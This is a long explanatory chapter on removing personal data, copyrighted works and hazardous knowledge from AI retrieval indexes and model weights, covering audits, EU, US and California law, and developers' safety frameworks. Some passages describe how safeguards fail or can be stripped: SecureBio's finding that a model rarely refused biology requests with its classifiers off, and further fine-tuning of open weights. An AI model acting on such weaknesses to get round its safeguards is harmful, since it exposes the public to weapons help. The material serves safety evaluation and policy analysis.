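The ratios are also easy to inflate. If the company split document search into separate paths for exact phrases, paraphrases and translations, and all three passed, test coverage would rise to 0.88 and pass coverage to 0.75 without any change to the system. The auditor should therefore set the list of paths and the weight of each before testing, and publish the table alongside the ratios.

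### A model audit statement

An honest statement for this case could read:

> The company asked us to check whether it had removed the report of the 3 March accident, and the injured employee's name in connection with it, from version 4 of its assistant. We examined the system on 1 December, with access to the assistant, its retrieval logs, its storage, its weights and the list of files used for fine-tuning. The company had deleted the report and its derived copies from the index and repeated the fine-tuning without the report. We searched the list of files for the report and close variants and found none, but we did not reproduce the training. Document search, cached answers and saved conversations passed our tests. With retrieval off, the assistant did not name the employee in any of 300 independent questions drawn from the attached set, so we are 95% confident that the leak rate for questions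 of that kind is below 1%. We did not try to recover her name by further training. Restoring last month's backup brought the report back. The search supplier holds a copy of the index that we could not inspect, and it acknowledged the deletion request but did not confirm the deletion. The removal is incomplete. Of six equally weighted paths, we tested five (test coverage 0.83) and four passed (pass coverage 0.67). The company should correct its restore procedure, and we should repeat these tests after the next index rebuild or model update.

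The statement supports a fairly strong claim about the live index and a weaker one about the weights, which depends on the company's list of files being accurate.

Commercial promises are usually much vaguer. Houghton (2026) writes in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, an article on the trade site Hypebot, that AI developers reassure hesitant artists that "we can always take it back out later". Houghton doesn't attribute the line to a specific company, so it is best read as a summary of a common sales pitch. Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy, cited in the article, warns that a promise to leave songs out of future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them.

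The pitch leaves out nearly everything in the audit statement, including the song, model version, method, test and deadline. "Take it back out" could mean deleting the recording from a library, blocking close imitations, changing the model's weights or leaving the song out of the next model.

Castle also considers the promise "practically fiction", according to Houghton. That is too harsh for a song added during fine-tuning, because the developer can repeat that stage without it. The criticism is fair for a song in the original training data, unless the developer is willing to retrain. An auditor could check a promise such as: "We will leave this recording and the copies we can identify out of the training data for the model we release next June, and let an auditor inspect the training files. Our current model was trained on the recording, so until then we will block outputs that closely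 match it."

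## Meeting legal duties to erase or take down

The law determines how much an operator has to remove, and an auditor can report how much of the removal succeeded. The employee named in the accident report has rights over her personal data, a novelist has rights over copies of her book, and a regulator can sometimes order a company to destroy a whole model. Legislators wrote most of these rules for databases, websites and search engines, so the rules suit retrieval indexes much better than model weights.

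### Erasing personal data from an index

In the European Union, the employee could rely on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires a controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data, to erase the data without undue delay if one of six grounds applies. For example, the company may no longer need the data for its original purpose, or may never have had a lawful basis for using it. The company normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex.

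The duty to erase has exceptions, including for legal obligations and legal claims. The company may need to keep a record of the accident in case the employee sues. That would justify keeping a copy in a restricted personnel file, but probably not one that the sales team can find using the assistant. The company might therefore have to erase the report from the index while lawfully keeping it elsewhere.

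Germany's federal and state data protection authorities (the DSK) have applied these rules to RAG. Their *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) notes that an operator can locate and delete each entry in a vector database, and apply ordinary retention periods to the database and the source documents. People have GDPR rights over any personal data in prompts, answers, source documents and the vector database, whether or not the model itself contains personal data. An operator who deletes a document but keeps its embeddings has therefore only partly erased the data.

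Article 17 doesn't define erasure, so it is less clear how thoroughly the operator must delete the data. Austria's data protection authority decided in 2018 that a company could comply by anonymizing data, and that the anonymization need not be completely irreversible. That decision helps an operator who has redacted a document well, but is little help to one who has only soft-deleted it.

The DSK's guidance assumes that one organisation runs the whole system on its own computers. If a supplier holds a copy of the index, Article 19 requires the organisation to tell the supplier about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A supplier that only processes data on the organisation's behalf must delete the data when instructed to.

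An operator who adds outside sources has to check that using them is lawful and that the data is suitable and accurate. The DSK considers that a web search typically fails these requirements. Many commercial assistants search the web, so enforcing this view would be a large task for regulators. The DSK also warns that a model may combine personal data from the index with personal data in its weights, and that this may not be apparent from the answer.

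### Delisting a page without deleting it

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* published notices that Mario Costeja González's property would be auctioned to recover social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices online, because it had published them lawfully, but ordered Google to remove the links. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to stop showing a page in results for a person's name, even if the page is lawful and stays online.

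This remedy, called delisting, is much narrower than deletion. The page remains at its source, and the search engine can still show it for searches that don't use the person's name. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the court added that EU law does not require a search engine to delist a page worldwide.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains delisting in its Guidelines 5/2019. These guidelines concern only search engines, and they say that delisting a page does not generally oblige the search company to erase it from its index or cache. Full erasure may be necessary in exceptional cases, such as when the company ignores a publisher's instructions to crawlers. The guidelines are therefore a poor authority for a general rule that an operator must erase every embedding or remove every trace from a model, and an argument for such a rule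 needs to be based on Article 17 itself.

Like a search engine, an assistant that searches the web can assemble a profile of somebody from scattered pages, which was the court's concern in *Google Spain*. But that case concerned lists of links, and delisting works poorly for generated answers. If a user asks who fell off a ladder at the depot, the question doesn't contain the employee's name, so a rule covering only searches for her name would not block the page, and the assistant could name her in its answer. A safer approach would be to stop the assistant from using the page in any answer that identifies her, which goes further than the court required of Google.

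### Whether weights contain personal data

Article 17 applies to weights only if they contain personal data, which the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in July 2024 that they do not. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), reasons as follows:

1. Training software breaks text into tokens and turns them into numbers. The name "Mia Müller" becomes the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model doesn't store the whole name anywhere.
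2. The weights record statistical relationships between fragments, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü".
3. The Court of Justice has treated internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person or that person's property. Fragments and their relationships do not.
4. Researchers can sometimes extract training text from a model, but this takes expertise, money and access to the training data for comparison, and may be illegal. The law counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort.
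5. The weights therefore contain no personal data. A person can demand erasure from the inputs and outputs of an AI system, but not from the model.

The first two steps prove little. A compressed staff list doesn't contain readable names either, but it still holds personal data. The Hamburg authority answers a similar comparison, between models and encrypted data, by pointing out that no key restores a model's complete training data. However, the employee only needs to show that the model holds one fact about her. The fourth step is weak too, because she can recognise her own name and injuries without seeing the training data.

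The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted five months later, rejects a general exemption for models. It finds that a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data, even if the developer didn't design the model to produce it. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that somebody could extract the data from the model or that a user could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and should accept a claim of anonymity only if the developer provides enough evidence.

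Under the opinion, models designed to give out personal data from their training when someone asks about a specific person are never anonymous. If the company fine-tuned its assistant on internal documents so that it could answer questions about staff, the employee would have a strong case that the assistant's weights contain her data.

Other German authorities seem closer to the EDPB than to Hamburg. Baden-Württemberg's authority said in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from the numbers an AI system uses to encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

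The EDPB's position seems better supported because it depends on what people can get out of a particular model. But an EDPB opinion doesn't bind the courts. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data stripped of names can be personal for one organisation and not for another that can't realistically identify anyone. On that reasoning, weights might be personal data for the developer that holds the training files but not for a company that rents the model. The European Commission has also proposed redefining personal data in its Digital Omnibus package, which was still under negotiation in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

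### Which change to the weights is enough

The EDPB confirms that people can request deletion when a developer has processed their data unlawfully, subject to Article 17's conditions, and that a regulator can order deletion without any request. But it does not specify how a developer should delete one person's data from a model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists unlearning and output filters as examples of additional safeguards. A developer can rely on its "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for training only if people's rights do not outweigh them, and safeguards may help it meet that condition. For instance, a developer could let people report that a model has memorised their data and then try to unlearn it. The EDPB warns against confusing such safeguards with measures that the GDPR already requires, so an operator can't cite this list as proof that a filter or an approximate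 unlearning method satisfies an erasure request.

National regulators have gone further, in somewhat different directions. The DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), German guidance from May 2024, says that filtering a model's output is not generally erasure under Article 17, because the model may still hold the data, but accepts that filters can help protect people. In a passage quoted by Digitalakademie BW (2024), it also requires operators to be able to correct false personal data, for example by correcting the underlying data or by retraining or fine-tuning the model.

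France's authority, the CNIL, is more flexible. In its recommendations of February 2025, it asks developers to consider retraining when a model contains the person's data, but recognises that the cost may be disproportionate. In that case, a developer may use an effective and robust output filter instead. In its more recent guidance on RAG, the DSK concedes that exercising these rights in models is a largely unsolved problem.

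*Generative AI and data protection* describes a complaint that the privacy group noyb made in Austria in April 2024. noyb said that ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for a person, and that OpenAI had neither corrected it nor answered a request for access to the data. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date alone. A filter would stop the false answer, but it might also hide true information that the public has a right to see.

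Repeating the fine-tuning without the accident report is the safest response to the employee's request, provided that the original model was not trained on the report. The right response is much less certain if a developer would have to repeat all of a model's original training. The developer could filter the output now, leave the data out of the next model and document its recovery tests. A French regulator might accept this, but a German one could reasonably object that the current model still contains the data.

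Responsibility may also be split between a model's developer and a company that deploys it. The developer may have to notify the companies using its model about an erasure. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, the EDPB expects the deployer to have made appropriate checks, such as whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. The HmbBfDI disagrees here too, and holds that unlawful training does not make using the model unlawful. The EDPB does accept that unlawful training should not affect later use if the developer really does make the model anonymous.

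### The Italian fine and its annulment

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. It accused OpenAI of failing to report a data breach, training models without an established legal basis, giving users poor privacy information, not checking users' ages and failing to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. None of the charges was a failure to erase data, so Xu and colleagues overstate the fine's relevance when they mention it as a response to privacy risks such as models memorising personal information.

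On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads on processing that affects several countries. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its case. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

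The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date, and had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It added that, under it, regulators would have to decide what kind of infringement had occurred before they knew which of them had the power to decide. The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it made no finding on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

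The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects Ireland to take up the substance of the case. PPC Land reports that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, doubt whether Ireland can act on conduct from before February 2024. If Ireland can't act on that conduct, perhaps nobody can. A single judge issued the judgment at first instance, and in June 2026 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) could still appeal to Italy's highest court. The Garante describes the removal of the decision from its website as temporary.

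An earlier order from the Garante is more relevant to removal. In April 2023 it required OpenAI to let people in Italy correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. The order treated erasure as the fallback, although erasing data from a model is often about as difficult as correcting it.

### California's rule for AI systems

California has settled by statute part of the question of whether AI models can contain personal information, which European regulators are still debating. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. A company therefore can't avoid the Act just by arguing that a model contains only numbers.

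The right to delete is narrower than this definition suggests, because it covers only personal information that a business collected from the consumer, and the Act excludes much publicly available information. Someone whose messages to a chatbot ended up in its training data has a much better claim than someone whose old address a crawler found on a public website. The accident report would be a mixed case, since the employee may have supplied some details and a witness or manager others.

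For an index, the regulations are fairly clear about what a business must do. It must permanently erase the information, remove anything that identifies the consumer, or combine the information with other people's data so that it no longer identifies anyone. Information in a backup can stay there until the business restores the backup or uses it for certain purposes. This suits the practice of keeping a list of deletions and reapplying it after a restore. The business must also tell its service providers to delete the information.

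The phrase "capable of outputting" is ambiguous when applied to weights. Suppose a company adds a filter that reliably keeps the employee's name out of the answers. The company could argue that the AI system, including the filter, can no longer output her name and so no longer contains her personal information. She could reply that the model still can, and that anyone with the weights could remove the filter. The second reading protects people better, particularly when a developer publishes its weights, but it is not clear from the statute which reading is correct.

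### Copies of copyrighted works in weights

Copyright law asks whether weights contain a copy of a work. Two courts gave apparently opposite answers within a week in November 2025.

In Munich, the German music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The regional court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed only as numerical values spread across the weights. German law permits copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers copies made for analysis, not lyrics that remain in the finished model. The court also held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

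The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the trained model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce any of Getty's works.

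| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs and other images |
| Main evidence about the model | It reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts | It did not store the works |
| Were the weights a copy? | Yes | No |
| Status | Open to appeal when the court issued it | The judge allowed Getty to appeal in December 2025 |

The two rulings conflict less than they seem. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and only the Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce the works in dispute. Both results are consistent with the view that weights contain a copy of a work if someone can extract it. The US Copyright Office took a similar approach in a draft report of May 2025, where the answer depends on whether the model has memorised a substantial part of the protected expression.

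Under the Munich ruling, a filter that blocks the lyrics would end the infringement in the answers but leave the copy in the weights. OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the model, and experiments by Jha and colleagues on songs suggest that this is hard without also suppressing other songs. Under the London ruling, the developer of a model like Stable Diffusion has nothing to remove from the weights, though it may still be liable if the model's outputs copy a protected work.

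### Notice and takedown for search and retrieval

US copyright law has a well-established procedure for removing links. Section 512(d) of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, protects providers of "information location tools", such as indexes and hyperlinks, from damages for sending users to infringing pages. To keep this protection, a provider must promptly remove or disable a link when it receives a valid notice from the copyright owner or learns of the infringement in some other way. It must also have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers.

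A search company has to follow the notice-and-takedown procedure only if it wants to keep its protection from copyright liability. If it ignores a notice, it loses that protection, but the copyright owner still has to prove infringement in court. Removing or blocking the entry that the notice identifies is normally enough, and the company doesn't have to search for other copies.

A RAG operator may link to a newspaper article, but it may also copy the article into an index and generate an answer from it. Section 512(d) protects against claims that arise from sending users to material elsewhere, so it fits the link well but fits the copied article and the generated answer poorly. Section 512(c) protects companies that store material at a user's direction. This might cover a novel that a user uploads to a file-search tool, but probably not articles that the operator's own crawler collects.

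Several publishers are suing over these other steps. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024, alleging that it copied their articles into its index and reproduced parts of them in its answers. In February 2025, a group of publishers including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic* brought similar claims against the AI developer Cohere. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025 to dismiss the claim that Cohere's summaries were close enough to the articles to infringe, but she did not decide whether the publishers were right. The *New York Times* sued Perplexity in December 2025.

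The claim about copying into the index could have the larger consequences. If that copying is lawful, an operator can respond to each complaint by deleting the article, but if not, the operator would need a licence before adding it.

In a related case, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 to rule on a dispute between the publisher Like Company and Google. The Hungarian court's questions include whether a chatbot infringes publishers' rights when its answer contains text from their websites, and whether training a chatbot involves reproducing the works it learns from.

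A takedown notice is of little use for changing model weights. Under Section 512, a provider responds to a notice by removing material or disabling access to it, but a model has no separate file or link for each article that the provider could remove or disable. A copyright owner who wants the weights changed would have to sue for infringement or negotiate.

### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can avoid the problem of removing particular data from a model by ordering the company to destroy the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this several times:

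| Company | Year | Conduct | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to collect their data | The data, and algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition, and keeping photos after they closed their accounts | Photos, face embeddings, and models trained on users' photos |
| WW International (Kurbo) | 2022 | Collecting children's data without parental consent | The data, and algorithms derived from it |
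| Rite Aid | 2023 | Using face recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards | Images, and models derived from them |

These orders covered both retrieval indexes and model weights. Everalbum, for example, had to delete embeddings as well as trained models. It was enough that the company had developed the models from data it had obtained or used unlawfully; the FTC did not have to prove that any photo could be recovered from the weights.

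The orders are weaker precedents than they look. Most were settlements, so no court tested the FTC's power to demand destruction. The models involved were also far cheaper to replace than a leading language model, and a judge might be reluctant to order the destruction of a leading model over a small part of its training data. The FTC's priorities have changed too. In December 2025 it withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the burden on AI innovation. That order had not required Rytr to destroy a model, but its withdrawal makes aggressive new orders seem less likely.

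European regulators claim a similar power. The EDPB says they could order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, so the regulator should consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data involved and whether the remedy is feasible and affordable. It may also consider alternatives such as retraining. A regulator could almost never justify destroying a large model over one employee's accident report, but might be able to if the model was built mostly from stolen medical records.

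US courts can also order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* asked for this remedy for both the training data and the models that incorporate its articles. Whether the remedy covers models would depend partly on whether weights count as copies. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors required the company to destroy its files of pirated books, but not the models it had trained.

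### Duties, layers and sufficient steps

| Duty | Layer | Sufficient step | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR erasure from an index | Index and derived copies | Delete the documents, passages and embeddings, and notify recipients | How irreversible the deletion must be |
| GDPR erasure from a model | Weights, if they contain personal data | Retrain or repeat the fine-tuning without the data | Whether unlearning or a filter is enough when retraining is disproportionate |
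| Delisting under *Google Spain* | Search results | Stop showing the page in searches for the person's name | How the duty applies to generated answers |
| Deletion under California law | Both, for information collected from the consumer | For an index, erase the information or make it unidentifiable | Whether a filter means that an AI system no longer contains the information |
| Copyright in memorised works | Weights and answers | Remove the work from the weights and keep it out of answers | Whether higher courts will treat memorised works as copies |
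| US notice and takedown | Links in an index | Promptly remove or disable the link | Whether any of the protection covers RAG answers |
| FTC destruction order | Whatever the order names | Destroy the named data, embeddings and models | Whether a court would uphold such an order against a large language model |

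## Making safety commitments about hazardous knowledge

Limits on hazardous knowledge come mostly from promises that AI developers make themselves, because erasure and takedown laws protect particular people and works, and hazardous knowledge has no owner who could file a request. Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous, and in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that accompany a new model.

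### Three promises

A claim like "our model can't help anyone make a biological weapon" could mean at least three things. Each requires different removals, and different evidence would show that the developer had broken the commitment.

| Promise | What the developer has to remove or control | What would show it broken |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not hold the knowledge | Hazardous text in the training data, or the knowledge in the weights | With retrieval off, the model does better than one that never learned the subject, perhaps after a little further training |
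| The system will not supply it | Hazardous passages in the index and in search results, and hazardous answers | The public version gives out the material, whichever layer it came from |
| Users cannot obtain serious help | Whatever makes a practical difference to an attacker, including access for people who misuse the system | People using the system get much further than people using only a search engine |

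A system can satisfy one promise without satisfying the others. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained satisfied the first fairly well, but they could use biology papers placed in their context, so attaching a search tool could break the second. A system that satisfies the second can still break the third, because a user can collect harmless-looking pieces over several chats, or paste in a paper and ask what it means. A system that repeats an alarming fact from a textbook breaks a strict version of the second promise without giving anyone much help.

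Developers also need to define "knowledge". Shumailov and colleagues use the word for anything available to a model, including its weights, the text in its context and evidence it could retrieve. By that definition, a company that has removed hazardous knowledge only from the weights can't say that its model lacks it.

The public presumably cares most about the third promise, which is also the hardest to test. Only the first still offers protection after someone steals or publishes the weights.

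### Frameworks and system cards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of a known kind. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

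Anthropic therefore does not make the first promise. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Its weights evidently hold a lot of virology knowledge, since it scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic relies instead on controls around the model. Classifiers check conversations in real time, only vetted users get exemptions, and the company pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. It judges the remaining risk of catastrophe to be low but "still not negligible".

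The card contains little about removal. Anthropic mentions "data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but doesn't say whether any of them targeted hazardous biology. The card's summary of the training process doesn't mention unlearning.

In the tests that involved people, participants used a version of the model without safeguards, generally with web search and research tools. Anthropic's short account of its automated virology tests doesn't mention search. Testing with search on is right for the third promise, because an attacker would have it too. But if participants do well, the result doesn't show whether the help came from the weights or the web. To make the first promise, a developer would have to repeat the tasks with search off.

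OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biology and chemistry and "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines Critical as the ability, "with the right tools and access", to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because this rating covers the model and its tools together, removing knowledge from the weights would lower it only if the tools couldn't compensate for the loss.

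OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities and safeguards in separate sections. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of the card's biology tests, Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model should have been unable to find the answers online or learn them in training. A high score would indicate scientific judgment, which an operator cannot remove by deleting documents from an index.

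Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels". O'Brien and colleagues quote the 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, in which Google warned that revisions over the next few months might reach the level for giving novices dangerous help. The forecast is for a model now several generations old, and it includes no commitment to remove hazardous knowledge. Google's model cards from late 2025 mention safety filtering of the training data, but in terms about as general as Anthropic's.

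The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists possible safeguards, including filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users, but doesn't require any particular one. Developers who sign the chapter commit to safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. They also commit to testing the model as it is expected to be used, including with its tools, so a developer that offers a model with web search should test it with search on.

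### Testing each safeguard separately

A developer that promises its system won't supply hazardous knowledge usually relies on several safeguards, and a test of the finished product can hide the failure of one of them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found an example before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested versions of the model that had different safeguards switched on with requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

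With every safeguard on, the system refused the task every time. But an early version of the model rarely refused when OpenAI switched off the separate biology classifiers, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model's refusal training was hardly working, which was not apparent while the classifiers were on. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers.

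A company that had tested only the finished product would have correctly reported that the product refused, without knowing that it was relying on a single safeguard. SecureBio also tested a version with no biological safeguards, which shows what an attacker could get if every safeguard failed. An auditor needs the developer's cooperation for tests like these because the public can't switch the safeguards off.

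### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. According to Moonshot's account, which Maier (2026) details in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. The company traced the improvement to security text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

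To measure the effect, it also trained a version without the removal. Both versions had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. They received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task.

| Version | Tasks solved (%) | Tasks failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the removal | 90.5 | 9.5 |
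| Released model | 81.0 | 19.0 |

The removal doubled the number of failures, but the released model still solved four tasks out of five. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to The Next Web. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and the removal prevented only about a sixth of that rise. An attacker who allowed the model more than three attempts would probably get a higher score.

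The stage at which Moonshot removed the material may explain part of the modest effect. The launch post on Moonshot's Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it would have inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security from its original training text. The other likely reason is that hacking and programming require overlapping skills. A model that can read kernel code and spot a memory error has much of the skill needed to exploit one, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be an excellent programmer. It scored 65.7% on a general test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

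Maier calls this with-and-without comparison rare, and other developers should copy it. It is good evidence that removing security material late in training reduces hacking ability somewhat, and that K3.1 Pro would not have met the first promise for hacking if Moonshot had made it.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. It also says that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that seldom gets a security review.

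The argument about defenders is reasonable, but the comparison with closed models is too generous. The public can use those models only through their developers' safeguards, while anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can remove whatever safeguards it has. An attacker can therefore get very different amounts of help from two models with the same hacking score. A promise to stay behind the frontier also sets no upper limit, because the frontier keeps moving.

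### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer of a hosted model runs it on its own computers, so it can decide which index the model searches, screen the results, watch for misuse and fix a failure for everyone at once. Moonshot gave up most of these powers over K3.1 Pro when it published the weights. AsiaOne notes that a developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the weights have spread.

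The developer of an open-weight model can't make the second promise, because each user builds the rest of the system, including the index. Shumailov and colleagues ask who is to blame when a user supplies harmless information and the model works out something harmful from it, but they leave the question open. In practice, the developer should test the model on the assumption that somebody will do this.

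OpenAI ran such a test before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It had already filtered the training data for hazardous biology, using filters first built for GPT-4o. Its researchers then acted as attackers, training the model further on biology tasks with access to a web browser. The model still stayed below the company's High threshold. The test combined further training with search, which together defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried.

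Mistakes with open weights are also permanent. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A safeguard that applies only to a hosted model may therefore delay access to a capability by less than a year.

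A developer that can change a hosted system can also weaken its promises about that system. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it still barred dual-use work such as virology. The change may well have been right, since a strict screen catches many harmless documents and questions, but anyone relying on the earlier level of blocking lost it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also lists a change to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A commitment about a hosted system should therefore include a date, a version number and an explanation of how users will hear about changes.

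### Databases for trusted users

Virologists and security researchers need much of the knowledge that developers would like to remove. One proposal is to train a model on filtered text and put the dual-use papers in a separate database that the model can search only for approved users, such as vaccine researchers. The open-book results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest this could work.

Keeping hazardous papers in a restricted database has several advantages over keeping the knowledge in the weights. The operator can withdraw one person's access, delete one paper and log every search. An auditor can list what the database contains. Someone who steals the weights gets little of the knowledge and still has to steal the papers. Wrongly flagging a harmless paper also does less damage, because the paper moves into the restricted database instead of disappearing.

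The main weakness of locking the database is that most dual-use papers are already public. An untrusted user can paste one into the chat, and the filtered model will read it just as it would for the vaccine researcher. Locking the database therefore protects unpublished results and carefully assembled collections much better than it protects ordinary journal articles. The operator would also have to screen what users upload.

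The approved users may also get a worse tool. A researcher planning a difficult experiment wants an assistant trained on the whole field, and a model that knows nothing about the field beyond five retrieved passages is a poor substitute. The open-book test was too easy to show how large this loss would be.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently restrict access to models rather than to databases. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, has a section on "trust-based access". Approved scientists get the model's full ability, which access to a database might not give them. But the public version holds the same knowledge, so its safeguards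 have to work every time. GRAM's removable modules would be a compromise between the two approaches.

### Whether retrieval adds danger

Some people doubt that screening an index is worthwhile, because a model that fetches a paper from the open web reveals nothing that people couldn't find with a search engine. Developers accept part of this argument when they measure danger. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the risk as help that attackers could not have got elsewhere, for example from internet search engines. On its 0-to-4 scale for rating help to weapons designers, anything no better than textbooks or a simple web search scores 0.

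The reply is that finding a paper is only a small part of the work. A search engine returns a page of links, and the reader has to choose among them, combine the information and understand it. A model can do all of that and answer questions when the reader gets stuck.

The best way to test these claims is to give one group a search engine and another group both a search engine and a model. Anthropic ran this test on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, giving participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. The groups were small, but a difference that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that models add nothing to search.

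A trial in a real laboratory that summer gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported on 153 novices who attempted a series of tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic code. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Beginners, at least, evidently find it much easier to write a good plan than to carry it out.

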